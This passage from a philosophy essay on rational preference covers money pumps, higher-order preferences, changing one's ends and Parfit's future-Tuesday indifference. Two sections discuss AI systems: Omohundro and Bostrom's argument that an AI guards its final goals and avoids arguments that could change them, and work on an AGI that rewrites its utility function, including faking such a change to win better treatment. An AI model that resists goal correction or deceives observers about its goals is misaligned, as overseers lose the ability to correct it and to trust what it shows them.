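She doesn't need McClennen's resoluteness for this, because at each point she considers only what is still possible. She never sticks to a plan for the sake of an option she has already passed up.

The two ways of reasoning give the same answer for anyone who satisfies alpha and beta, which may be why backward induction looks so compelling. But the collector violates alpha, because her preferences are cyclic. An exploiter who insists that she reason backwards relies on a method she has no reason to accept unless she already chooses as if from a ranking.

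This reply does not protect every collector. In the pump by Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, a collector who would be content with A, B or C can refuse to pay the dealer to go away, and end up with B or C. But a collector who would be content only with A, without paying, can't get it, because she would take C at the last offer. Before running a pump on someone with cyclic preferences, a critic should therefore ask what they would choose from everything on offer, because the pump gives the critic an argument only if they are choosy enough.

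### Does a criticism have to move anyone?

All of this depends on the premise that a rational criticism must give the person criticised a reason to change that she can recognise. Ahmed does not defend this premise, and invites readers to treat his essay as tracing its consequences. One consequence is that preferences need no reasons. Ahmed prefers avocado to broccoli, and telling him that he has no reason for this could not change his preference, because lacking a reason to keep it does not give him a reason to switch. He extends this to Parfit's example of a man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays.

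The premise looks less plausible when we apply it to beliefs. If a gambler is certain that red is due and no argument will change his mind, we don't conclude that his belief is rational. Someone who thinks that only some ends are worth pursuing can likewise say that a person with terrible but stable preferences is wrong, even if nobody can convince him of it. Ahmed's only answer is that he is interested in a different feature of rationality, its ability to move the person being criticised. Ahmed's condition is therefore better evidence of what argument can achieve than of which preferences are acceptable.

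Even as an account of what argument can achieve, it is too optimistic. Ahmed concedes that a weak-willed person may see that her choices frustrate her ends and still be disposed to make them. Such a person at least has a reason to restrain herself, but the wine drinker may not think she has one if she reasons backwards. She predicts that she will have two glasses without the host's help and one with it. She prefers two to one, so she turns down his offer. If a critic reminds her that she would have chosen one glass from the full range, she can reply that this is only one of her dispositions, and that in a choice between one glass and two she has always wanted two.

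Ahmed's definition of foresight rules out this reply, because it requires a person to aim, whenever she can, for what she would choose from the full range of outcomes. But someone who reasons backwards also looks ahead, and Ahmed gives no argument that would persuade her to put her choice from the full range above her choice between two glasses. If he can claim that nobody can talk the stamp collector into backward induction, the wine drinker can equally claim that nobody can talk her out of it. His argument will persuade her only if she thinks the choice from the full range expresses what she really wants. Many people probably would think so, but a critic has to ask them, as in Gilboa's test.

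### Whether reasoning can remove a preference

If the stamp collector accepts the criticism and wants coherent preferences, can she reason her way to them? John Broome asked this in *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013). He complained that most writers on rationality describe its requirements and then stop, as if anyone who knew a requirement could obviously reason her way to meeting it.

Broome describes reasoning as a conscious activity in which a person follows a rule that takes her from attitudes she has to a new one. These attitudes need not be beliefs. Someone who intends to swim and believes that swimming requires undressing may conclude, "So I shall undress", and thereby form an intention. Someone may also think, "Rome rather than the mountains, and the mountains rather than home, so Rome rather than home". She is thinking about the places, not about her own mind, and she forms a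 new preference.

Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2019), in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, turned this account into a formal model. They represent a mind as a set of attitudes. A reasoning rule consists of some premise attitudes and a conclusion attitude, and if a person has all the premises, the rule adds the conclusion. Following Broome, they assume that explicit reasoning never removes an attitude and never starts from the absence of one. They then ask which requirements a person could always satisfy by following some set of rules, whatever attitudes she began with:

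| Type of requirement | Example | Can reasoning secure it? |
|---|---|---|
| If you have certain attitudes, have a further one | If you prefer A to B and B to C, prefer A to C | Yes |
| Do not have certain attitudes together | Do not prefer both A to B and B to A | No |
| Have at least one of several attitudes | Prefer A to B, prefer B to A, or be indifferent | Only by making some consistent minds inconsistent |

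The first result holds because requirements of this type have the same form as the rules. For each one, the person can adopt a rule that supplies the missing attitude. Dietrich and colleagues prove that these rules never make a consistent person inconsistent, where being consistent means having attitudes that could all belong to one rational person. Gilboa also describes using transitivity this way. If a person has been persuaded that A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, transitivity completes a proof that A is at least as good as C.

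The second result implies that reasoning won't fix the stamp collector's preferences. If she reasons by transitivity from her preferences for A over B and B over C, she comes to prefer A to C, but she still prefers C to A. She can also derive a preference for B over A and for C over B. Since she now prefers A to C and C to A, she can even derive a preference for A over itself by the same rule. Her three original preferences become nine, one for every ordered pair of stamps, including each stamp paired with itself. Her strict preferences are now transitive, but she is much further from a sensible ranking. The general result is just as simple to prove. If a person starts with a forbidden combination of attitudes and reasoning can only add to them, she still has the combination at the end.

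The third result affects people with preference gaps, such as Sartre's student. He could fill his gap by following the rule "always come to prefer staying at home to fighting". But suppose he also preferred fighting to some third option, and that option to staying at home. Applying the rule would then turn his consistent attitudes into a cycle. Any other rule that filled the gap would cause a similar problem for someone. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that if a person's existing attitudes give him no way to reason towards a ranking, we might doubt that rationality requires him to have one.

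They don't think every requirement of this type can be dismissed so easily. Buridan's ass stands between two identical bales of hay and starves because it can't decide which to eat. Broome's solution is that the ass may correctly reason towards going left or going right, and is free to choose which. But in the model, nothing stops the ass from following both rules and forming both intentions, and it could not then reason its way out of either.

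These results depend on Broome's view that reasoning only adds attitudes. Theories of belief revision allow people to drop beliefs as well as form them, and if reasoning can do the same for preferences, the difficulty disappears. Broome denies that it can, because when the collector thinks through her cycle, the most she can conclude is something like "I ought not to prefer C to A". That is a new belief about her preference, and she may have it while the preference remains. He expects automatic processes outside her conscious control to remove the preference.

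Dietrich and colleagues describe three ways in which reasoning could help those processes. It could undermine whatever the unwanted preference was based on, so that the preference fades. It could produce new attitudes that prevent an old one from being renewed, as a belief that the sun is out may replace an earlier belief that it is raining. Or a preference she has consciously worked out could displace one she formed without thinking.

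If the collector's preference for C over A fades after she has seen the cycle, the argument has changed what she wants, whether or not that last step counts as reasoning. But the critic can't rely on that step, because someone can accept every premise and inference, agree that she must give up one of her preferences, and still have all three.

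## Preferences about one's own preferences

A stamp collector who sees that her preferences form a cycle but still prefers C to A may wish she didn't. That wish is a *higher-order preference*, a preference about which preferences to have. It gives a critic a new basis for argument, because the critic can compare what the collector wants with what she would like to want.

### The unwilling addict

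The standard example comes from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A man is addicted to a drug and always gives in to his craving, but he hates the craving and wishes it didn't control him. Frankfurt contrasts him with an addict who has the same craving and no opinion about it. A critic can tell the first addict, but not the second, that he is at odds with himself.

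The unwilling addict does not violate the axioms of expected utility theory, because taking the drug and craving it are different things to have preferences about. He might rank three outcomes, from best to worst:

1. He has no craving and does not take the drug.
2. He has the craving and takes the drug.
3. He has the craving and does not take the drug.

Richard Jeffrey's *Preferences among Preferences* (1974) treats preferences as things that an agent can rank along with everything else. An addict, for example, might prefer losing his craving to taking the drug, and taking the drug to resisting the craving. This ranking is transitive, and he can act on it. If a clinic offers to remove his craving, he should accept, and if there is no clinic, he should take the drug. So his higher-order preference gives him a reason to get rid of the craving, but not to resist it while he has it. Anyone who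 thinks his preferences are irrational needs a further condition on rational preference.

### Nozick's conditions

Robert Nozick proposed such conditions in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). He thought that every theory of rationality includes choosing effective means, and he asked whether that was the whole of it. His list of 23 conditions on rational preferences begins with the standard axioms. Pacuit (2010), in *Rationality*, a set of lecture slides, summarises several of the others:

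| Condition on a rational person | What has to fit together |
|---|---|
| She does not desire something while also desiring not to desire it. | Preferences at different levels |
| If she prefers x to y, she has a reason to prefer x, or a reason to prefer having that preference, or she would switch for a small gain. | Preferences and reasons |
| Her preferences are in equilibrium with her beliefs about what caused them. | Preferences and beliefs |
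| She has no desire that she knows to be impossible to fulfil, and no goal that she knows she has no way of reaching. | Preferences and beliefs |
| Some of her goals are stable. | Goals at different times |

The unwilling addict fails the first condition. Someone would fail the third if she learned that she wanted to be a doctor only because her father used to praise doctors, and then found that the ambition no longer appealed to her but she still had it.

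A terminal preference can meet the second condition even though nobody can give a reason for it, because a person may have a reason to prefer having it. A father who wants his daughter to flourish for her own sake would not switch to another child for a small gain, but he may have a reason to prefer being a father who cares about his daughter. The man who wants to howl at the moon can also meet the condition if his evenings would be empty without it.

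None of these five conditions favours an end over its opposite. Suppose a woman prefers peace to war and would rather have that preference than the opposite one. If we reverse both preferences, she prefers war to peace and would rather prefer war, so the two levels fit together as well as before. If we do the same to the unwilling addict, he prefers to abstain but wishes he craved the drug, so he is still at odds with himself. Conditions about fit between levels therefore have the same limitation as the axioms.

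Nozick also held that, other things being equal, a rational person wants the preconditions for making any choices, such as being alive. This condition does restrict the content of preferences, because if we reverse all the preferences of someone who satisfies it, she will prefer being unable to choose and will no longer satisfy it. It implies that preferring to be dead for no reason is irrational.

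The restriction is mild, though. A person in great pain may prefer death for a reason, so the fault in a bare preference for death depends on what else the person wants. Hubin calls a desire intrinsically irrational only if its fault depends on nothing outside it, so this preference does not qualify. Most people already want to be able to choose, because it helps them get other things. Nozick's condition matters only for someone whom choosing doesn't help in this way, and a Humean can ask why that person should want to be able to choose.

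### Why should the higher preference win?

Nozick's first condition requires the addict to give up either his craving or his wish not to have it. Most people assume he should give up the craving, but the wish is a preference too, even if it is a higher-order one. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that adding a higher-order preference to the conflict only increases the number of competing preferences, and doesn't explain why any of them should prevail.

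When a person's desire conflicts with a desire not to have it, sometimes the
higher-order desire is the one they should give up. A. C. W. Bethel imagines wanting a Porsche and also wanting not to want such things. He might reasonably conclude that he should get rid of the second desire because it is spoiling his fun.

The addict could appeal to a third level and say that he is glad to disapprove of his craving. But a critic can ask what supports that preference too. Nobody has infinitely many levels of preference, so the addict will eventually reach one that no further preference supports. He is then like Hume's man who hates pain and can't say why.

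Frankfurt answered that a person can commit himself decisively to one of his desires, and that questions about higher levels then no longer arise. But this makes the commitment the source of authority, and people can also commit themselves to the lower desire, as Bethel's driver might without hesitation.

The addict seems different from the driver probably because we assume that the drug is ruining his health, his marriage and his work. He wants to keep these things, and that counts against the craving whether or not he also has a preference about the craving itself. If the drug were free and harmless, and he still wished he didn't crave it, it would be much less obvious which preference he should give up. A critic can point out the conflict and ask him to resolve it, but he can do so by giving up either the craving or the wish to be rid of it.

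### Why agents usually protect their ends

If agents can have preferences about their preferences, they can decide to change a terminal preference. They have to make that decision by some standard, and the only one they have is what they want now.

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would usually try to preserve their final goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this *goal-content integrity*. An agent is more likely to promote its present final goals in the future if it still has them, so it has an instrumental reason to keep them from changing. The argument does not apply to subgoals, which an intelligent agent will revise whenever it learns something relevant.

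Suppose an AI system wants only to maximise the number of paperclips, and is considering whether to want thumbtacks instead. Call its present utility function U₁ and the proposed one U₂. It has to compare two expected values:

- E(U₁ | it keeps U₁)
- E(U₁ | it adopts U₂)

The system uses U₁ to evaluate both keeping its end and changing it. Suppose it would make 1,000 paperclips if it kept its end, and 5,000 thumbtacks but no paperclips if it changed it. Then keeping the end is worth 1,000 and changing it is worth 0. The system's later self would value the thumbtacks, but U₁ gives no weight to that. By the same reasoning, the system should avoid listening to an argument that might make it care about thumbtacks, unless listening would lead to more paperclips.

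Bostrom allows several exceptions. An agent may have reason to change its final goals if other agents can see them and would treat it better after the change, or if others simply want it to have different goals. Storing a complicated goal may take more resources than it is worth if part of it covers a situation that will almost never arise. And some final goals are about the agent's own goals, as when someone wants to become a person who is moved by compassion. She doesn't lose by this change, because it is part of what she wants.

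Bostrom also observes that humans often seem happy to let their ends drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those ends are. A couple who don't much like children may still decide to have one, predicting that they will come to love it for its own sake. They may value becoming people who care about someone else in that way, or want to experience being parents and accept that their goals will change as a result. In either case, they can justify acquiring a new end by appealing to ends they already have.

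### A partner who can read one's preferences

An agent can lose a lot by protecting its ends when others can see them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects in separate cells can each stay silent (cooperate) or confess (defect). The numbers below are the first suspect's payoffs, and her partner's are symmetric.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 30 | 10 |
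| She defects | 40 | 20 |

She gets 10 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever her partner does. He is in the same position, so both defect and get 20 each, although they would have got 30 each if both had cooperated.

Now suppose each suspect can read the other's preferences, but not the other's choice, before choosing. David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that each should adopt a disposition to cooperate with anyone who has the same disposition, and that acting on this disposition is then rational. MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, replies that the disposition benefits the first suspect only until her partner has chosen. After that, she would do better to drop it and defect. Her partner can foresee this, so he will defect as well. If she has made the disposition impossible to drop, it will force her to cooperate against her own preferences, and MacIntosh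 denies that being forced to do something makes it rational.

He suggests that she change her preferences instead. Doing so serves her original preferences, because it raises her payoff from 20 to 30. When the time comes, she will cooperate because she wants to. She will also have no motive to change back, since she will no longer have the preferences that defecting would serve.

She has to choose her new preferences carefully. Suppose she and her partner both come to like joint cooperation best, so that it is worth 40 to each of them and exploiting the other is worth only 30. If p is the probability that her partner cooperates, her two options are worth:

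- Cooperating: 40p + 10(1 − p)
- Defecting: 30p + 20(1 − p)

At p = ½, both choices are worth 25. Cooperating is better if p is above ½ and worse if it is below. But she can't work out p from her partner's preferences, because he faces the same uncertainty about her.

MacIntosh's solution is a conditional preference. Roughly, the agent should prefer to cooperate with people who share this preference and to defect against everyone else. Two people who can see that they both have it will cooperate, and each will get 30, as measured by their original preferences.

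He regards this as a defence of morality, because his suspects come to care about doing the right thing for its own sake, whereas he thinks people in Hobbes's theory behave well only because they fear a penalty. But his suspects also prefer to defect against anyone who would cooperate unconditionally, since cooperating in return would gain them nothing, and most moral codes would not recommend exploiting such generous people.

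### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) describes a case where an agent would profit from intending an action that is of no use to anyone. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He can reliably detect your intention, and he will pay you in the morning, before you are due to drink. You keep the money whether or not you drink the toxin.

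In Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire will pay you if tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon, whether or not you then drink it. You already know tonight that by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink it. Kavka concluded that you can't form the intention, however much you want the money. People intend to do things because of what they expect to get from doing them, and you would get nothing from drinking the toxin.

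MacIntosh (1993), in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, thinks that you should come to prefer drinking the toxin. You could then intend to drink it, and you would collect the money and be ill for a day, which is well worth it by your original preferences. He proposes a general test, on which a set of preferences P is rational only if having some other set would not do more to bring about what P aims at. This test also explains why agents usually protect their ends. The paperclip maximiser keeps its end because no other end is likely to lead to more paperclips, and it should adopt a different end as soon as doing so is likely to produce more.

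MacIntosh believes that if people understood this, their preferences would change automatically, much as beliefs change to fit new evidence. If their preferences didn't change, he suggests taking a pill, trying hypnotherapy or keeping different company. The first claim is hard to believe in the toxin case, since most people could follow the reasoning and still not want to drink the toxin. The second is more plausible, but then the argument only persuades you to take the pill, which then changes what you want.

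### Satisfying a preference by losing it

MacIntosh discusses a case in which changing one's preferences looks much less attractive. Someone with no marbles wants as many as possible, and another person offers him five if he will come to hate marbles. He gets nothing if he refuses, but if he agrees, he will own five marbles and wish that he didn't.

MacIntosh thinks the agent should agree. A critic might say that the agent would gain nothing, because a preference can't be satisfied once it has gone. MacIntosh compares the agent to someone who buys life insurance because she wants her family to be secure after she dies. She will have no preferences when the insurer pays, but her purchase still makes sense because wanting her family to be secure is different from wanting to enjoy their security.

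The critic might instead say that the man should consider his later preferences as well as his present ones. MacIntosh replies that he can't follow both, because they rank the same outcomes in opposite orders. If he cares now about whether he will be content later, that is one of his present preferences and he should count it. If he doesn't care, he has no reason to give his later contentment any weight. A Humean should find this reply agreeable, but anyone who thinks that prudence is a requirement of reason will reject it.

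Another worry is that, if people are defined by what they care about, the man who accepts the marbles will no longer be himself. MacIntosh considers someone with the values of Christ who wants to minimise harm, and can prevent an attack only by acquiring Dr. Strangelove's taste for retaliation. He argues that this person survives the change because he reasoned his way to it from his old values. If someone had altered his brain against his will, he might not have survived.

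But some people want to keep the preferences they have. If the man wants to keep loving marbles at least as much as he wants marbles, then by MacIntosh's own test he should turn down the offer. A strong enough higher-order preference of this kind protects any end from this sort of argument.

### An agent that rewrites its utility function

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, apply similar reasoning to an AI system that can change its own utility function. (The orthogonality thesis is Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.) They expect the system to make such a change mainly when it expects the change to serve its old function better, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its function. If they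 couldn't observe it at all, the system would gain nothing by changing. But the system would do best of all if it could get the same treatment by only pretending to change, so other agents will look for evidence that is hard to fake.

An agent can also have non-cooperative reasons to change its own preferences. If two agents have to agree on how to split $100, one that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80, but two such agents will get nothing. A paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies could make itself detest green paperclips. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would increase the number of paperclips, as it originally wanted.

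Changes that are sensible one at a time can also end in disaster. Suppose the paperclip maximiser would make 30 paperclips by working alone. It allies with a thumbtack maximiser, and to build trust, both change their utility functions to give half weight to each product. They expect to make 50 of each, so both gain by their old functions. Then a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips threatens war unless they adopt its values. Fighting would leave them with 40 of each, while giving in would produce 100 thumbtacks and no paperclips, which is better by their new functions.

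| Option | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Value by the original function | Value by the shared function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 30 | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| Fighting the third agent | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Giving in | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

They give in because giving in scores higher than fighting on the shared function. The former paperclip maximiser now wants there to be no paperclips, which is the opposite of its original goal. It approved each of the two changes by the standard it had at the time.

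The agent could have avoided this by making the first change only on the condition that it would never accept another change that was worse by its original function. Miller and colleagues add that the agent's partners will also care how easily it can change again. A thumbtack maximiser has little reason to trust an ally if another change could easily erase the ally's new preference for thumbtacks.

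They also consider a world in which many equally advanced agents compete for scarce resources and even a slight disadvantage is fatal. Each agent could gain an edge by caring a little less about its original end and a little more about whatever makes others treat it well. They argue that all the survivors might end up with almost the same utility function. This conclusion rests on simple games and imagined scenarios, and it assumes that the agents cannot coordinate to limit the competition. An agent much more powerful than the others would have no reason to change. Even if the survivors converged, it would be under the threat of extinction, and a different environment might have favoured different ends.

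### Reasons of the wrong kind

A million dollars is a reason to *have* a preference for drinking the toxin, but not a reason to think that drinking it is worth preferring. If the billionaire had asked you to want to drink vinegar or stand on one leg, the money would have been just as good a reason to want that. Philosophers call this a reason of the wrong kind. In Roger Crisp's example, a demon threatens to hurt him badly unless he prefers a saucer of mud. The threat gives Crisp a strong reason to want to have the preference, but it doesn't make the mud any better.

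This objection is decisive for an anti-Humean, because she wants to know which ends are worth having, and bribes and threats have no bearing on that. A Humean can reply that nobody has a reason of the right kind for any terminal preference. If a father can give no such reason for wanting his daughter to flourish, then the preference for mud is no more defective than his for lacking one.

But the distinction still matters to a Humean who wants to know what argument can do. Frankfurt describes a doctor who treats addicts and thinks he would understand them better if he craved the drug himself. This gives him a good reason to want the craving but no reason to want the drug. He can conclude that the craving would be useful and still not feel it, just as someone in Broome's account can conclude that she ought not to prefer C to A and still prefer C. By contrast, when Hume's man learns that a fruit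 tastes bad, he stops longing for it without any further step, because he has learned something about the fruit.

The arguments for changing one's preferences are therefore arguments about means, in which the means is a new end. Unlike the consistency arguments, they can apply to an agent whose preferences are perfectly coherent. A selfish suspect with such preferences, who knows exactly what they involve, can have a good reason by her own standards to stop being selfish towards certain people. The stamp collector, by contrast, had to give something up only because her preferences conflicted.

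The same argument works just as well on agents with opposite ends. Suppose one person wants to save the world and another wants to destroy it, and each faces a Prisoner's Dilemma against a partner who can read preferences, with payoffs measured by his or her own ends. Becoming a conditional cooperator will help each of them achieve their original ends. The would-be destroyer has no reason to change if his partner can't read his preferences, or if he wants to keep his present ends more than he wants anything he could gain by giving them up.

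## Thought experiments about strange but consistent preferences

Someone who wants to destroy the world may have consistent ends and nothing to gain by changing them. A critic who still calls him irrational has to argue that the desire itself is irrational. Philosophers who think such criticism is possible often start with Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday.

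### A man who ignores future Tuesdays

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes a hedonist who cares a great deal about how his future experiences will feel, and cares equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays. Offered a very painful operation next Tuesday or a much milder one on Wednesday, he chooses Tuesday.

Parfit rules out the mistakes that might explain this choice. The man knows that the operation will hurt more on Tuesday, that he will be the one who suffers, and that "Tuesday" is just a name on a conventional calendar. He disregards the pain only in advance, and when Tuesday comes he will mind it as he would on any other day.

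The argument against him has four steps:

1. He prefers the worse of two pains.
2. All he can say for his preference is that the worse pain will come on a Tuesday.
3. That is no reason to prefer it.
4. "Preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational."

Parfit stipulates the first two steps as part of the story. The second matters because people can have reasons to choose the worse pain, such as penance or a wish to toughen themselves, and Parfit does not call such people irrational. A Humean can accept the third step, since she thinks nobody has a reason for a terminal preference, but she has to reject the fourth.

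Parfit argues that reasons to act come from the features that make a thing worth wanting. Someone who reads a witty book usually reads it because it is witty, and his desire to read it is not itself his reason. If Parfit is right, a desire for something with no such features gives no reason to act.

This standard is more lenient than it sounds. Parfit exempts likes and dislikes of sensations, so nobody is irrational for loving cold showers or hating the squeak of chalk. He also admires Thomas Nagel's whimsical wish that there should be parsley on the moon. He uses "irrational" to mean "open to rational criticism", which is a matter of degree.

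Parfit argues that the man might stay indifferent even if he thought clearly about it, since he already knows the facts. A Humean might hope otherwise, but if she defines clear thinking so that nobody with this preference counts as thinking clearly, she has already decided that the preference is irrational.

### Lines at a mile and at a year

Parfit compares the Tuesday case with cruder versions of ordinary attitudes, because readers may distrust their reactions to a case so bizarre. In one of these, a man cares greatly about everyone who lives within a mile of his home and very little about anyone further away. He gives generously after a flood three-quarters of a mile away, but not after one at a mile and a quarter. He really does care less about the more distant victims, and is not just following a policy to limit his giving.

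Another man cares equally about everything that will happen to him in the next year, and half as much about everything after that. He would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months' time over two weeks in 11 months' time, because the three weeks count for only one and a half.

Many people care more about their neighbours or the near future, and Parfit does not think this is clearly irrational. But he objects that these two men draw an arbitrary line, based only on where or when the suffering happens. The blog post *Examples of irrational desires* (2007) similarly argues that such preferences are ad hoc and fail to treat like cases alike. This objection does not apply to a man who cares about no one but himself, and Parfit says his indifference, though deplorable, may not be irrational.

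### Filling in the psychology

Sharon Street defended the Tuesday man in *In Defence of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She asks us to imagine him in detail before we judge him. The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) sets out her argument and tries to answer it.

Suppose first that he is exactly as Parfit describes. On Monday he books the agonising operation, and at midnight he starts to care about it and tries to cancel. His earlier self has in effect plotted against his Tuesday self. *Rational choice* shows how someone could exploit this conflict. Suppose he faces 5 units of pain on Tuesday afternoon and 5 on Wednesday afternoon:

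| | Tuesday's pain | Wednesday's pain |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 5 |
| After Monday's offer: 3 more on Tuesday for 1 less on Wednesday | 8 | 4 |
| After Tuesday morning's offer: 2 less on Tuesday for 2 more on Wednesday | 6 | 6 |

He gladly accepts the first offer because he cares only about Wednesday. By Tuesday morning he cares about both days equally, so he has no objection to the second. He ends up with an extra unit of pain on each day, which is worse by his own standards on any day. So he may seem irrational to us because of this conflict between his preferences at different times, and a critic can point it out without claiming that any pain is worth avoiding.

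To remove the conflict, we can make him indifferent to Tuesday's pain on Tuesdays as well. Street calls such a man Indy. Perhaps because of some odd evolutionary history, he becomes detached from pain every Tuesday, like a monk walking calmly over hot coals. He feels the sensation but it doesn't trouble him, and he doesn't dread it beforehand or regret it afterwards. Pictured this way, he no longer seems so clearly irrational. Indy is one of Street's "ideally coherent eccentrics", as is Allan Gibbard's coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make others suffer.

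*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* objects that Indy is no longer an example of future Tuesday indifference. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because pain had stopped bothering him. His preference may therefore be a response to how pain feels on Tuesdays rather than to the day itself.

The post proposes a test of whether Indy is really indifferent to Tuesdays. He can choose intense suffering next Tuesday or moderate suffering on Wednesday. A machine will produce the experience and, if necessary, convince him on Tuesday that it is Wednesday, so that his usual detachment does not protect him. If he chooses Wednesday, he is just trying to suffer less and was never really indifferent. If he chooses Tuesday, he is, according to the post, as irrational as Parfit thought.

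This is a good reply to anyone who finds Indy reasonable because he doesn't suffer. But an Indy who chooses Tuesday can still have consistent values. On Tuesday he will beg for the pain to stop because he falsely believes that it is Wednesday, and on Monday he can say that he gives no weight to a plea based on a mistake. A critic can then only insist that agony is worth avoiding on any day. Ahmed concludes that the critic cannot show a consistently indifferent man that he is wrong by his own standards, because his choices never frustrate his ends.

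### A reason that everyone has

The demand to treat like cases alike also doesn't imply that agony is worth avoiding. A man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays could satisfy it by caring about Tuesdays as he does about other days, but also by ceasing to care about pain on any future day, or by wanting agony on all of them. Chappell (2021) remarks in *Parfit's Ethics* that a man who became indifferent to all future agony would only compound his error. A critic needs a claim about pain itself to say this.

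Parfit made one in *On What Matters* (2011). His Agony Argument is directed at subjectivists, who hold that all reasons for acting come from the agent's desires:

1. Everyone has a reason to want to avoid all future agony, and to try to avoid it.
2. If subjectivism is true, someone who doesn't care about his future agony has no such reason.
3. So subjectivism is false.

David Sobel replied that a subjectivist can deny the second premise by holding that if a person will later have a reason to get something, he already has a reason to help bring it about. The original Tuesday man will want the pain to stop once it begins, so on this view he has a reason on Monday to avoid it. Chappell doubts that this principle is in the spirit of subjectivism, since it bases the man's reasons on desires he doesn't yet have. It also gives him a reason to *avoid* the pain but not to *want* to avoid it. If he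 were instead going to want agony just as strongly, the principle would give him an equally good reason to bring it about.

A subjectivist can also reject the first premise. Most people will find that hard to do, so the argument shows what is hard to accept about her view. But it can't persuade someone who sincerely doesn't care about future agony, because he disputes its first premise.

Chappell thinks that a theory which only tells people how to pursue what they happen to want gives them no reason to pursue it. A Humean would answer that the desires themselves provide the reason.

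Parfit's side rests on a different account of rational choice, which Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, calls neo-Aristotelian. It still multiplies values by probabilities and adds up the results, but the values measure how good each outcome is, not how much the agent prefers it. Suppose the Tuesday operation involves 10 units of pain and the Wednesday one involves 1. The Tuesday man's utilities for them are 0 and −1, so he maximises utility by choosing Tuesday. If pain is equally bad on every day, their goodness is −10 and −1, so on this account the rational choice is Wednesday.

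Wedgwood mentions that one could challenge the Humean account by asking what authority preferences have over what people should do. If people can resist their preferences, perhaps they sometimes should. But his main argument is meant to work on Humean terms. He argues that even a rational agent's preferences, as Humeans understand them, need not satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, so there may be no utility function that represents them. He thinks the axioms become plausible only if we understand preferences in terms of expected goodness.

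If he is right, Humeans lose a theory they have relied on. They could still keep their view of ends and accept weaker rules of consistency, as defenders of preference gaps do. His argument also would not establish what is good, so the objectivist would still have to show that agony on a Tuesday is bad. How much freedom her theory leaves in what to prefer depends on how many things she counts as equally good.

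### Caring less about what is further away

Almost everyone cares more about pain this afternoon than about similar pain next year. Like the Tuesday man's preference, this *bias towards the near* is about when things happen. In another work from the same year as his book, Parfit (1984) imagines that he can put off a painful treatment until the hospital has equipment that will halve the pain. If he cares half as much about things a year away, he will now care only a quarter as much about having the treatment then as about having it now.

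Whether such a bias leads to inconsistent plans depends on how concern falls with distance. Suppose a woman needs dental work that will cause 10 units of pain at an early appointment or 15 units a week later. With a *constant* discount rate, each week of delay reduces the weight of a pain by the same proportion, say 20 per cent. With a *declining* rate, the first week of delay makes a large difference and later weeks make less. For example, a pain t weeks away might have a weight of 1/(1 + t), so that a week's delay halves the weight of a pain due today but takes only about 8 per cent off one due in ten weeks. The table shows how much she minds each appointment:

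| When she decides | Constant rate: early | Constant rate: late | Declining rate: early | Declining rate: late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten weeks before the early date | 1.07 | 1.29 | 0.91 | 1.25 |
| On the early date | 10 | 12 | 10 | 7.5 |

At the constant rate, she always minds the late appointment 1.2 times as much as the early one, so she books the early one and keeps it. At the declining rate, she also books the early one, but changes her mind in the last week. A receptionist could charge her a small fee to book the early appointment and another to postpone it, and she would end up with the late one, which she could have had for free.

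A critic can therefore use a declining discount rate against the woman who has it, much as she can use cyclic preferences against a stamp collector. The critic cannot do this with a constant rate, however steep it is. If a man's concern halves with every week of delay, he will accept 1,000 units of pain in ten weeks to avoid a single unit today, because dividing the later pain by 1,024 makes it count for slightly less than one unit. His plans are stable as long as both pains are in the future.

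After the ten weeks, he will probably wish he had chosen differently, because, like most people, he cares much less about pain once it is over. His discount rate does not cause this regret. If he applied the same rate to the past, a unit of pain ten weeks ago would count for 1,024 units now, and he would stand by his choice.

An opponent of all near bias has to argue that timing doesn't affect how bad a pain feels, and so can't be a reason to care less about it. Parfit is more cautious in *Reasons and Persons*, where he says it is perhaps defensible to treat greater distance in time as a reason for caring less, but not to let concern drop suddenly after 12 months.

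### Pain that is over

The handbook chapter *Time* (2013) calls a person *future-biased* if she would rather have bad things in her past and good things in her future, other things being equal, and claims that most of us are future-biased to some degree. In one of Parfit's surgery cases, a patient wakes in hospital and can't remember whether he suffered for ten hours yesterday or will suffer for one hour later today. Many people in his position would hope they had already suffered the ten hours, although that would mean far more pain overall.

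The bias towards the future may hide the bias towards the near. People often hurry to get a pain over with, which seems to be evidence that they have no bias towards the near. Parfit explains this by their stronger wish to have pains behind them and pleasures ahead. As an example of keeping a pleasure ahead, he remembers deciding on his tenth birthday that from then on he would always eat the marzipan last.

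The bias towards the future also seems to depend on whose pain it is. Weijers (2019), in *What's Going On with Parfit's Surgery Cases?*, argues that people do not often have this bias. He suggests that they may have it when deciding in the moment for themselves or for a loved one nearby, but not when deciding for a distant stranger. If a stranger's past pain matters as much as their future pain, it is harder to claim that pain matters less once it is over.

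Defenders of future bias can reply that it is harmless because nobody can change the past. But there are two arguments that the bias affects what people choose.

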